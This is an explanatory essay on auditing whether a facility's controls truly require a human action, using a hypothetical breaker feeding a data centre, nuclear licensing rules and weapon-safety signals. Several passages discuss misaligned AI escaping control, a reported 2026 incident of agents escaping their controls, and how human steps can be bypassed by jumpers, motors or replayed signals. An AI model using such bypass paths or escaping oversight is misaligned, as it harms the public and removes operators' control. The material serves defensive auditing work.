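# Auditing whether a facility's controls really require a human action

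## Control systems, operators and the claim an inspector must test

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, computers, wiring and motors that measure a physical process and move the machinery that changes it, as in a power grid, a waterworks or a reactor. Much of this equipment runs for days without anyone touching it. Some acts, such as closing a particular breaker, moving a control rod or arming a weapon, are critical operations, and the firm or state that runs the facility (the owner) may claim that they cannot happen until a person turns a key, presses a button or cranks a handle. The person's action is called the human step. An inspector auditing the claim has to find out whether the hardware and software enforce the human step, or whether the person is there only by custom or contract and the owner could remove them without changing what the facility does.

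### How a command reaches a machine

In a tank whose pressure has to stay below some limit, a sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal. A controller, in industry often a programmable logic controller (PLC), reads that signal many times a second, compares it with a target and sends a command to an actuator, the device that does the physical work. Here the actuator is a motor that opens a vent. The pressure falls, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle starts again. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described this loop in general terms. A controller issues control actions, gets feedback on their effect, and so holds the process within set constraints. She was writing about weapons, but the loop is the same.

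A hazardous tank usually also has a separate safety system with its own sensor, logic and valve. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when the pressure passes a limit, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers keep the two apart so that one fault does not disable both. The supervisory system sits above them and is a set of computers that collects readings from many controllers, sometimes across a whole region, and sends commands down to them. The operator, the person at the controls, watches all this on a screen and acts by clicking on a symbol.

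Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, arranges these parts according to the Purdue model, a standard way of drawing industrial networks. Sensors and actuators are at Level 0, local controllers at Level 1, supervisory systems and operators' screens at Level 2, site-wide systems at Level 3, and the owner's business networks at Levels 4 and 5.

An operator's click therefore starts at Level 2 and travels down, becoming a network message, then a value in a controller's memory, and finally a voltage on a wire. The motor responds to that voltage. A scheduling program that sends the same message produces the same voltage, and nothing at the actuator shows whether the operator or the program sent the command. A command path is any chain of signals, wiring or software that can make the actuator move, and several command paths can meet at one wire.

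### Advice and automatic control

Some automation only advises the operator, displaying findings from the plant's data, such as that a transformer is running hot or a line should come out of service. Nothing changes until the operator acts. Other automation sends the command itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of both kinds, citing models at Level 3 that recommend actions to operators and small pre-trained models that run inside some modern PLCs and do jobs such as balancing load. The agencies think large language models are almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions in such plants.

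Whether a system is automatic or advisory does not depend on how sophisticated it is. A protective relay in a substation follows fixed logic and acts within milliseconds, and it is fully automatic. A large AI model that only prints recommendations is advisory. *"Human in the loop" isn't enough*, published on the electricity industry site Energy Central, accepts AI that advises grid operators but strongly objects to AI that replaces them. Energy Central's *AI and critical infrastructure* leaves millisecond decisions to relays and PLCs, as now, and adds the condition that the person must not face a deadline after which the model decides for them. This condition rules out a common way of presenting automatic control as advice, such as a program that displays a proposal and carries it out after ten minutes unless somebody objects.

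If an advisory program already has a network route to the controller, changing one setting may be enough to turn its advice into commands. In the electricity sector, the owner largely decides whether to allow this. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the sector. They suggested that high-consequence actions may need a manual fallback, while tasks such as producing a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation.

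### Who wants a person in the path

Nuclear weapons are the oldest case of requiring a human action. A launch can't be undone, and warning systems sometimes fail. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that an alert of incoming missiles was a malfunction. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reactor rules have a more everyday purpose. American regulations have long reserved the controls that change a reactor's power for licensed operators, so that a trained and accountable person makes the change, even though the reactor can shut itself down without help.

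Campaigners and some governments want a treaty that would keep a person in control of an autonomous weapon's decision to attack. The laws of war place duties on people, and somebody has to answer for a mistake. The Carnegie Council piece questions whether supervision can achieve this, since automated systems now decide in milliseconds, while Petrov had 30 minutes.

A 2025 Virginia statute requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, a requirement that a hurried signature might satisfy. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* classes this requirement among the most minimal of its kind.

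A newer reason for wanting a human step is the worry that an AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it might pursue goals of its own against human interests. The argument starts from AI's continuing dependence on human labour. As the research group AI Impacts put it, chips need electricity from a grid whose power plants people run, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably be killing itself too. In January 2026, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra listed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence what an AI would need to do without people: robots to repair the power supply and the buildings, and beyond that to mine quartz, make chips and build new power stations. She noted that an AI able to do all this might still depend on people if they had kept building and maintaining the power plants themselves.

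Some proposals would deliberately keep these systems dependent on people. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) proposed banning AI from the control of power generation, gas lines and water treatment, so that a rogue system would have no way to reach the public. A forum post, *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, proposed a softer rule that would allow only narrow, specialised systems. The bluntest version, a reader's comment at Understanding AI that carries no authority, is to ban humanoid robots and "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". The Sociable, reporting on a study by the RAND think tank, lists four things an AI would need before it could cause human extinction: the aim, control of key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Requiring human action at critical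 physical points would make it harder for an AI to control those systems or survive without maintainers, but it would not change the AI's aim and would do little to prevent deception.

The argument also has a political form. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states tend to serve their citizens because states have needed those citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can fill those roles, states have less reason to serve them.

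*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* records a disagreement between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee over how long AI will depend on people. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median guess of fifty, because robots break down and the people who run chip factories have a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also discussed a harder case for the proposal, in which an AI makes all the decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought such a society would need tens of millions of people, where Cotra had imagined thousands, and he agreed that it could come well before full self-sufficiency. People would still have to operate every breaker by hand, but they would do so at the AI's direction, so the requirement for human action would protect nobody.

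In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), control over what an AI depends on preserves leverage over it, but if a small group holds that control, everyone else's position depends on how the group treats them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI that had already escaped control would be in no hurry, so its need for human maintainers might only delay human extinction.

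These objections do not refute the narrow claim that an AI cannot run a grid alone while certain switches need people, but they do affect how much that claim matters and for how long. It matters very little if the switches do not need people, or if the people cannot refuse to operate them.

### Why the audit is unusual

Safety engineers mostly assume that people will be slow, absent or mistaken, and try to show that the plant stays safe regardless. The tank's safety valve opens whether or not anyone in the control room acts. To make that more certain, designers add a second sensor, a second processor and perhaps a second route to the valve. For an inspector testing whether a human action is required, each addition is another command path that might work without a person.

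The evidence needed is also different. A few successful trials are strong evidence that a valve opens on command, but no number of trials in which an operator presses a button and a breaker closes will show that the breaker needs the button. To show that the human step is necessary, the inspector has to establish that every command path includes it. A single overlooked path without that step (a bypass path) makes the claim false, however well everything else works.

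An inspector can easily run a related test by mistake. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* argues that plants and hospitals should test whether their staff can carry on when AI tools go offline. That test is sensible, but passing it would not show whether the machines can operate without the staff.

The nearest precedent is the prevention of accidental nuclear detonation, where engineers also had to show that something could not happen. By Leveson's account, they used simple mechanical parts, kept software out, and relied on three principles. Roughly, these were isolation (shielding the firing circuits from stray energy), incompatibility (choosing an enabling signal that an accident would not imitate) and inoperability (making vital parts stop working in a fire or crash). These measures guarded against accidents, whereas a facility's owner, and perhaps its software, can search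 for a route that the designers missed.

### Faults, owners and hostile software

A fault is the simplest way for a machine to act without the required human step. A short circuit can put a voltage on the wrong wire and move the machine with nobody near it. Design errors are harder to find, because nothing has to break. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a better-placed missile, which was live. The pilot had acted and every component had met its specification, but nobody had chosen to fire a live missile. Engineers can estimate how often a relay's contacts weld together, but Leveson argues that software does not fail at random in that way, so a probability of failure means little for it.

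The owner may also remove the person without telling anyone, because staff cost money and slow things down. *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from MIRI, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team review every recommendation, while the other simply follows them. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the firm that reviews loses. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that AI systems should get a person's informed approval before any consequential act, but conceded that there would be a lot of pressure to drop the rule because of the delay. He also warned of the opposite problem, saying that New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. Since a job can remain after it is no longer needed, an inspector can't tell whether a facility's controls require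 a human action by counting the people in its control room.

Quiet automation can happen without a plan to deceive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how control can slip away through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions, each of which saves some time or money. Smaller utilities, according to Stewart and colleagues, often buy their tools ready-made, so new automatic functions could arrive with a product that the owner chose for other reasons. The owner may keep every formal power throughout, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can retain legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it hard to intervene because it no longer has a workable alternative. This threat is particularly difficult for an inspector because the owner supplies the drawings, escorts the visit and has the building to itself afterwards.

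An owner can be sincere but wrong about a facility's controls if its software acts against the owner's wishes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) recounts a 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls, leading OpenAI to overhaul its response system. According to another post at Energy Central, there is no way to determine beforehand whether an AI agent on the grid will take a damaging action of its own. The owner's sincere statement is therefore weak evidence. Such software can use only what the network connects to, so it cannot turn a crank, though it might persuade someone to turn one.

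So a device can be secure against one threat but not another. A handle that must be moved by hand will stop a hostile program, but an owner could bolt a motor onto it in a weekend.

### The switching station

From here on, the example is a hypothetical switching station that connects a high-voltage grid line to the feeder for a large data centre. This setting suits the argument about AI. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* observes that people can copy a model and smuggle chips, but a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts stays in one place and needs transformers, substations and a grid connection. The data centre also has backup supplies, so opening one breaker would not necessarily turn it off.

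Between the line and the feeder stands a circuit breaker, a switch that can carry and interrupt very large currents. A charged spring closes it, and an electrical coil releases the spring. The coil is the actuator, and it can receive its current in four ways:

- A technician turns a hand switch on a panel inside the station.
- A message arrives from the owner's control centre. An operator may have typed it, or a scheduling program may have sent it.
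- A protective relay, having opened the breaker because of a fault on the line, waits briefly and closes it again. Many faults on overhead lines, lightning for instance, are gone within a second or so, and reclosing saves a long outage.
- An engineer, on site or at a distance, opens a maintenance session on the station's controller and commands its output directly.

A disconnector sits upstream of the breaker, on the grid side. Its metal blades leave a visible gap in the line when open. It has no motor, and a person moves it with a crank. It cannot safely interrupt a heavy current, so staff open it only after the breaker has opened. While the disconnector is open, closing the breaker sends no grid power to the data centre.

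The owner claims that this breaker cannot close unless a person acts. The claim covers only closing, because the relay must be able to open the breaker as soon as a fault appears, without waiting for a person.

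## What it means for an operation to require a person

Read loosely, the owner's claim that closing the breaker requires a human action would be true of almost any machine, since somebody built the relay and somebody installed the scheduling program. An inspector can test the claim only after the owner has said which action it means, which closing of the breaker that action is for, and how recent it must be. Even then, the claim involves three properties, called here necessity, human origin and real decision, and establishing one does not establish the others.

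### Necessity, human origin and real decision

Suppose the owner says the human step is turning the hand switch. Necessity means that no bypass path exists, so in every sequence of events the installed equipment allows, the breaker stays open unless somebody turns the switch. The step can be necessary even if turning the switch does not always close the breaker, since the spring may be uncharged or a relay may be blocking it. Because necessity depends on what could happen, neither a long record of closings by hand nor successful trials can establish it.

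Human origin means that a person, not a machine, performed the required action. Strictly, necessity already includes this, because a motor fixed to the switch would create a command path with no person in it. The two are still worth separating because they need different evidence. An inspector can trace the wiring and find that every command path runs through the switch, but the wiring looks the same whether a hand or a motor turns the switch.

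A person makes a real decision only if they have the information, the time and the freedom to refuse. Much of the thinking about this comes from weapons, including the US Air Force's rules on human intent in nuclear weapon software and the long diplomatic argument over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, starts from the premise that somebody who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, adds that the machine must present its data in a form a person can understand and give reasons for what it proposes. It also calls for training against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. None of this helps an operator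 who will lose her job if she refuses, so an inspector has to ask about that separately.

Any of the three can hold while another fails. If a technician checks the line, thinks about it and turns the switch, but the relay could have closed the breaker without him, necessity fails. Suppose the owner then removes every command path except the one through the switch, but fits the switch with a motor. An engineer studies the load, decides freely and tells the motor to turn. The decision is real, but no person turned the switch, so human origin fails. Necessity also fails, because a program could run the motor too. If the owner removes the motor, and the technician turns the switch whenever a voice in his earpiece tells him to, with no view of the line and no right to refuse, then necessity and human origin both hold but the technician has decided nothing.

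### Staff on site, overrides, vetoes and licences

Several common arrangements appear to require a human action but don't. The easiest way to identify them is to ask what would happen if everybody at the facility did nothing. If a breaker could still close, for example, closing it doesn't require a person, even if people are present.

A manual override allows a person to act but does not require anyone to. An operator in the control centre may be able to close the breaker or cancel a closing that the scheduling program has planned, but on most days she does neither. If she does send a command to close the breaker, and it only duplicates one the program was about to send, her action is a nominal human step, meaning one that could be removed without changing what the facility can do or does.

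Supervision with a veto is easy to mistake for a requirement that a person act. Amoroso and Tamburrini set out five levels of control over a weapon, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the third level, a program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks while a supervisor keeps the power to abort. The person may sit at the same screen with the same information in both cases. If she falls asleep or the link goes down, there is no attack under the approval rule, but under the veto rule the attack goes ahead because nobody has aborted it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a veto for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which defend occupied places against rockets that may arrive too fast for human reactions. That may be a good reason not to require human approval for those systems.

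A licence or job description that names a responsible person establishes who is accountable for the breaker, but that person can be fully accountable even if the breaker closes automatically. Roff and Moyes list accountability as an element of human control alongside timely human action, not as a replacement for it.

### What American reactor law asks for

American rules for reactor licences distinguish between operating equipment and consenting to its operation. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), the owner may let only licensed operators manipulate the reactor's controls, with limited exceptions. The regulations define "controls" as apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying down). Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, which could include a valve elsewhere in the plant. Someone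 without an operator's licence may work that equipment, but only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.

Paragraph (i) covers who does the work, and paragraph (j) covers who must agree to it. Paragraph (j) requires more than a veto, since an operator cannot consent to an action without knowing about it. Both paragraphs impose duties on the owner, but neither requires equipment that cannot move without the operator. A plant could comply for forty years with a command path in its wiring that would withdraw a control rod with nobody there. A clean compliance record under 50.54 is therefore decent evidence of who normally acts, but weak evidence that the operation requires a person.

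A newer set of rules, Part 53, loosens the link. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted it in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 is optional, and *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the older Parts 50 and 52 remain available, so 50.54 still matters.

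eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* sets out the operating duties under Part 53. It keeps the ban on unlicensed people manipulating the controls almost unchanged, but it no longer requires a licensed operator's consent for staff to work other equipment that affects the reactor. Staff may now do so "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a licensed operator, who can monitor the plant without knowing that a colleague is about to move a particular valve.

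Part 53 goes further for load following, which means raising and lowering a reactor's output as demand changes. The owner may allow it if at least one of three things can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation: a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with more cautious limits than the usual one. A machine alone can therefore meet this condition. The monitoring condition on other equipment also does not apply during load following. According to eCFR, the new rules require more of people in other situations. Staff who need to depart from the licence in an emergency must first get approval from a senior operator or an equivalent, so a person must make a decision before staff act. When staff alter the reactor core, a licensed person must supervise directly and have no other duties at the time, except at plants that can refuel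 while running. That rule ensures that someone is present and paying attention, but it does not make the operation depend on them.

A person can also hold an operator's licence even if the controls never need them. Part 53 has a category of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, broadly those that do not count on operators to limit an accident. For these plants, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone employed in a post that may involve the controls, provided that they observe the licence's restrictions.

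The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, meant for microreactors and similar low-hazard designs, would go further. It would let applicants plan for remote or autonomous operation and write their own fitness-for-duty programmes where an operator's action is not critical to safety. According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The NRC published the proposal on 1 May 2026 and, as the law firm Pillsbury reported, took comments until 15 June. A separate package of 17 measures, which Power Magazine dates to 1 July, would amend Parts 50 and 53, among others. An inspector who relies on any of these rules should therefore check the wording in force at the time.

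### How old a human act may be

Load following under a standing permission shares a problem with the switching station. Suppose the operator ticks a box that lets the scheduling program close the breaker whenever power is cheap, and the program closes it a thousand times over the next three years. All thousand closings trace back to that one action by the operator. Roff and Moyes reject this arrangement for weapons. They argue that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order, and that each attack needs its own legal judgment. They concede that nobody has settled where one attack ends, since a single attack may involve several uses of force against several targets.

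A breaker is easier to count. It has three poles, one for each phase of the supply, and a turn of the switch that closes all three is one closing. If the breaker then opens and closes again, that is another. The owner's claim can therefore be made exact. For every closing at a time *t*, there must be a human act, intended for that closing, at a time *h* such that

*t* − *T* ≤ *h* ≤ *t*,

and no act may serve for two closings. *T* is the greatest age at which an act still counts. Necessity then means that the installed equipment permits no closing without such an act. The ticked box fails at the second closing at the latest, whatever value *T* has. The definition also disposes of the argument that a person is always involved because a person built the relay.

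A timer is a harder case. On Friday the technician sets the breaker to close at three o'clock on Tuesday morning. He performs one act for one closing, and he chooses both the breaker and the hour. The user of an autonomous weapon may know less. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, write that the core problem with such weapons is that their surroundings trigger them, so the person who activates one does not know the specific target, or the time or place of the force that results. The technician knows all of this about his breaker, but he does not know whether a repair crew will be working on the feeder on Tuesday.

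Roff and Moyes ask that a person start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and they allow that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. The right value of *T* therefore depends on how quickly the facts that mattered to the decision can change, so no single value suits every facility. An act from last Friday is far too old if a crew can reach the feeder within fifteen minutes, but a longer *T* might be defensible if a lock keeps everybody away from it until Tuesday. Boulanin and colleagues' measures of control include limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, which also restrict how far the facts can change from what the user knew. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly let commanders choose targets in advance, but they require a person to confirm that the situation has not changed before approving the attack. At the station, a technician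 would have to check the feeder on Tuesday and then press a button.

Automatic reclosing fails the definition. If the technician closes the breaker on Monday and lightning strikes on Thursday, the relay opens the breaker and closes it again a second later. The technician's action on Monday counts for only one closing, and he knew nothing about Thursday's fault, which might have been a broken conductor lying on the ground. The owner therefore can't defend the second closing by arguing that the relay only restored the state the technician chose. As long as the relay can reclose the breaker on its own, the claim that the breaker cannot close unless a person acts is false.

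The owner could disable automatic reclosing or allow it as an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme for weapons, a strict default with exceptions written as if-then rules, would work here. For example, if a person closed the breaker and the relay then opened it because of a fault, the relay may close it once within two seconds. An inspector can test a rule that specific, and the rule would not allow the relay to restore power after an operator had opened the breaker on purpose. It would still leave a command path that involves no new human action, and the inspector would have to establish that only a real fault can trigger that path.

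The disconnector has no motor, so closing it involves the best-protected human step at the station. But a technician cranked it closed three years ago, and power has passed through it ever since without anyone touching it. Today it would not support a claim that the data centre cannot *receive* grid power unless a person acts, because requiring a person to make a change has no further effect once the change is made. To make the supply itself depend on people, the owner would need a permission that expires unless somebody has renewed it within the last *T*. A forgotten renewal would then black out the data centre.

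### Whether a required person makes the plant less safe

The main objection to required human steps is that people make mistakes, take time and get hurt. A technician may turn the wrong switch. If he has to drive forty minutes to reach the right one, a fault that cleared in a second causes an outage of most of an hour. He also has to work near high-voltage equipment, which could injure him. Engineers automated many protective functions for these reasons, and requiring people to perform them again could cause deaths.

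A human action can be necessary without being sufficient, which answers part of this objection. The owner can add the human step and keep every automatic check. If a closing requires the program to command it, the relay to allow it and the technician to turn a switch, the technician can prevent a closing but cannot cause one that the automatic equipment would have blocked. This protection lasts only if designers keep the checks as strict even though a person is now watching, and the human step can still cause delay.

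Delay is dangerous when a person is needed to stop a dangerous process, because the process keeps running if that person is absent. If a person is needed to start it, their absence leaves it off. A sensible rule therefore requires a person to start the process and lets anyone or anything stop it. This is why the owner's claim covers closing the breaker but lets the relay open it. Roff and Moyes' conditions similarly require a person to begin the use of the technology but allow another system to make the timely intervention. By this standard, the automatic refusals in Part 53 are unobjectionable. Part 53 is more doubtful in not requiring a person to accept the demand.

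This answer assumes that off is the safe state, which is often untrue on a power grid. An open breaker can leave a hospital on its generators and a waterworks without pumps. The current that the line was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip as well. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so if a data centre drawing several hundred megawatts suddenly disconnects, the surplus raises the grid's frequency until generators reduce their output. Sometimes closing a breaker is the protective act, as when it connects a backup supply to a reactor's cooling pumps. After a wide blackout, a rule that required a person at every breaker would prolong the outage. A hostile program could also use the freedom to open breakers automatically to cut off a town, and the owner's claim about closing does not rule that out.

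The case for requiring a person therefore depends on which position of the breaker does more harm when nobody comes. The case is fairly strong for the data centre's feeder. The site has backup supplies, and an hour's wait for a technician would mostly cost money, though without the exception for reclosing, a passing thunderstorm could mean a call-out. The case is much weaker for a feeder that serves a town and its hospital, and the owner would do better to keep automatic closing and not claim that a person is necessary. An owner who makes that claim for every breaker in a region gives its own engineers good safety reasons to build bypass paths, which the inspector will then have to find.

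## Devices that make an operation wait for a person

An owner can enforce a human step in five ways: physically separate the machine from its energy, wire a hand-operated contact into the actuator's supply, withhold information that the machine needs, have software check a switch, or tell staff what to do. These methods are listed by how much an inspector must take on trust, from least to most. They would rank differently by how hard they are for the owner to remove, because a short wire can defeat a good contact, while a coded mechanism may have to go back to a workshop.

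### Physical separation

When the station's disconnector is open, an air gap breaks the circuit, and no message from the control centre can close the gap. A removable link does the same job on a smaller scale. It is a piece of the conductor that a technician takes out and carries away. A worker can also padlock a switch or valve in the off position and keep the key.

American workplace law relies on this last method. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to lock or tag machinery off before anyone services it, so that it cannot start during the work. OSHA (1989) expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths and 60,300 injuries a year. The worker has to shut the machine off at an energy-isolating device, which eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147* defines as "a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". Disconnect switches, hand-operated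 circuit breakers and valves in pipes qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not.

A stop button interrupts a small current, and the loss of that current makes a larger switch cut the power. The supply stays live up to the larger switch, so the machine can keep running if the switch's contacts have welded together, or restart if a stray voltage or a program energises its coil. The training site OSHAcademy groups relays, timers and PLCs with stop buttons because none of them physically isolates equipment from its energy.

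OSHA (2007) applied the definition strictly to ElectroGuard, a product that let workers lock out a machine from a remote station. OSHA decided that ElectroGuard did not meet the definition because it cut the power by operating control-circuit devices, even though its manufacturer argued that it met three recognised industry standards. OSHA allowed it only for minor, routine servicing during production.

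The agency has not always been so firm. OSHA (1998) answered a request from Procter & Gamble about a "safety disconnect system" for process machines, where hand-operated disconnects at every point of access were impractical. ISHN's *Lockout or tagout?*, a trade press article, quotes an OSHA letter that found a system of that name "inherently fail-safe" and equal in function to an energy-isolating device. For years many readers took the letter as approval of any similar system. OSHA (2019) then asked the public when control-circuit devices could safely take the place of energy-isolating devices. Safety and Health Magazine's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to publish a proposed rule by November 2026 that would probably cover computer-based controls.

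A more permissive rule could make sense for protecting fitters, because a well-designed control circuit may fail so rarely that a fitter is safe behind it. But the fitter's employer is not trying to start the machine, and an inspector checking whether a human action is required can't assume the same of the facility's owner or its software. Even the present definition covers only whether energy can pass, not who can let it pass again. A disconnect switch with a motor drive might meet the definition while open, even though a program could close the switch.

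The inspector can see the gap in the disconnector from the ground, without a drawing. She has to trust that no other line feeds the data centre and that staff will open the blades again next time. To remove the human step, the owner would have to fit a motor or leave the disconnector closed.

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, describes a kind of removable link in early nuclear weapons. A green plug kept the bomb's electrical circuits shorted and safe. Shortly before release, somebody inserted a red plug that completed the circuits. Electromechanical switches later replaced the plugs and performed the same function, with no noticeable difference in ordinary use. After several accidents in the 1960s, engineers tested the switches, along with cables and circuit boards, under accident conditions. They found that the parts behaved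 unpredictably and could let stray electricity reach the charging circuits.

### A hand-operated contact in the supply

The coil that releases the breaker's spring needs current. An electrician can cut the coil's supply wire and join the ends to two metal contacts, which a spring holds apart until someone turns a knob to push them together. The contacts are then in series with the coil, so all its current must pass through them. Unless someone turns the knob, the coil gets no current, even if the relay, the control centre and the maintenance session all issue close commands. This doesn't depend on a program reading the knob's position correctly.

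OSHA would class the knob as a selector switch and reject it for lockout, because full line voltage remains at the breaker, a few centimetres from where a fitter might put his hand. The knob supports the owner's claim much better than that classification suggests, because the claim is about whether the breaker can close, and the coil can't release the spring without current. OSHA's definition puts this knob in the same category as one that merely sends a signal to a computer, so an inspector has to distinguish between the two.

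The inspector can see less here than at the disconnector, because the gap between the contacts is only a few millimetres wide and sits inside a housing. She can have the supply turned off, put a meter across the terminals and watch the reading change as the knob turns. She can also follow the wire by eye where it is exposed. She must trust that no other wire joins the two sides, and that no second supply reaches the coil beyond the contacts. A two-pole switch, which breaks the wires on both sides of the coil, reduces the second risk, because a single stray voltage cannot then drive a current through the coil.

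The need for a person is easy to remove. A short wire across the terminals makes the knob a human step in name only, and the front of the panel looks unchanged. A motor on the knob would have a similar effect.

To guard against a single careless or disloyal employee, an owner can put two such contacts in series, too far apart for one person to reach both. The Department of the Air Force (2023) similarly requires American missile launch systems to be designed so that no one operator can send the launch command.

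### Information that the machine does not hold

A bomb falls in much the same way whether the crew released it or the aircraft broke up around it. According to Donnell, this is why sensors that detect the fall could not, by themselves, show that anyone meant to use the weapon. Sandia solved this by requiring a person to supply a signal that an accident would be very unlikely to produce.

The signal goes to a strong link, a rugged switch in the barrier around the parts that cause a nuclear detonation. The switch keeps electrical energy out until it receives the right pattern. Some part inside the barrier serves as a weak link. An accident such as a fire will destroy the weak link before the strong link fails, so the weapon should stop working while the barrier is still intact.

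Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the unique signal to a walk through a maze with no way back. The signal is a fixed sequence of events, normally 24, each of type A or type B. An event might be a long or short pulse, or a push or pull on a rod. Steel teeth in the strong link typically represent the pattern. Each correct event advances the mechanism one position, and a single wrong event locks it in the safe state.

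If A and B were equally likely and independent, an accident would produce any given pattern with probability (1/2)²⁴, about 1 in 17 million. Spray and Cooper reject that assumption, because accidents are not random in this convenient way. A loose wire may touch the same terminal again and again. Suppose a faulty source produces A with probability *p* each time. The chance that it generates a pattern with *a* events of type A and *b* of type B is

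*p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ.

The probability of matching a pattern of 23 As and one B is highest at *p* = 23/24, where it is about 1 in 64. With 12 of each, it is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it is about 1 in 17 million. Any bias in the source makes a match with the balanced pattern less likely, so the designer doesn't need to know the bias.

Equal numbers of each event are not enough, because a live wire swinging between two terminals would produce the balanced pattern ABABAB… almost every time. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A is followed by A about as often as by B, and likewise for B. They allow no more than four identical events in a row and reject patterns that are periodic, symmetrical or full of repeated strings.

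Spray and Cooper wanted each safety subsystem to have a probability of failure below 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, with the pattern contributing almost nothing to it. They allowed for undetected weaknesses, and even if a hidden regularity made a match 1,000 times more likely, the probability of a match would still be only about 6 in 100,000. A strong link that the crew could reset remotely needed a longer pattern, because a fault might also reset it and allow repeated attempts. For these links, they assumed a fault that went uncorrected for 30 days. One such device used a pattern of 47 events.

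This works only if the pattern is not stored anywhere in the machine beforehand. Spray and Cooper propose keeping it in a separate component, such as a memory plug, a smart card or a bar code, which a person inserts when the weapon is to be used. The device that reads the component passes on one event at a time and stores none of them. Nobody then has to prove how the cables and processors in between behave in a fire, because they contain no pattern to release. Air Force rules also forbid weapon software from storing the prearm signal.

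Some systems broke this principle for convenience. For the 47-event pattern, crews typed eight hexadecimal digits on a keyboard, and a module further along expanded them into the full sequence. This reduced the number of possible inputs from 2⁴⁷ to 2³², a factor of 32,768. Worse, the module already held the arrangement of the pattern, so it could turn a crude input into a correct signal, and it often sat close to the weapon. Spray and Cooper concluded that designers should avoid keyboards altogether. The same objection would apply to a breaker controller that accepts a short PIN from a technician and then generates the real closing code itself.

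A unique signal is much weaker evidence of a human action when somebody who knows the pattern could be faking it, and the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. An owner who has the pattern can copy it into a computer, and a hostile program that has seen it once can send it again. A code that changes for each closing would stop a simple replay, provided that the secret that generates it stays in a device that no program can reach. Spray and Cooper recommend a seal wire or similar tamper-detecting feature at the operator's console, but they intend it for a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

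Some unique signals come from the weapon itself. Spray and Cooper distinguish "intent" subsystems, where a person enters the pattern, from "trajectory" subsystems, where the weapon generates or releases it after sensing its own flight. A person's action started that flight but did not supply the signal.

An inspector can look at the memory plug in its safe and check who signs it out, but she can't see whether a copy exists. Cooper, in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, considers systems that do hold the signal in an intermediate memory, and warns that misusing them brings a false sense of complacency. The mechanism is also hard to examine because, Donnell writes, checking whether finished hardware will survive an accident often destroys it, so manufacturers have to control production closely and test samples. The Department of the Air Force certifies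 the nuclear safety of designs, but its safety branch isn't required to confirm that the manufacturer built the parts to match the design.

### A switch that software reads

A key switch on a control panel may look identical to the hand-operated contact, but the wires at its back run to an input terminal on a controller. Turning the key puts a voltage on that terminal, and the controller records a 1 in its memory. The controller's program permits the close command only when the 1 is present. A confirmation button on an operator's screen works the same way, but without a key or wires.

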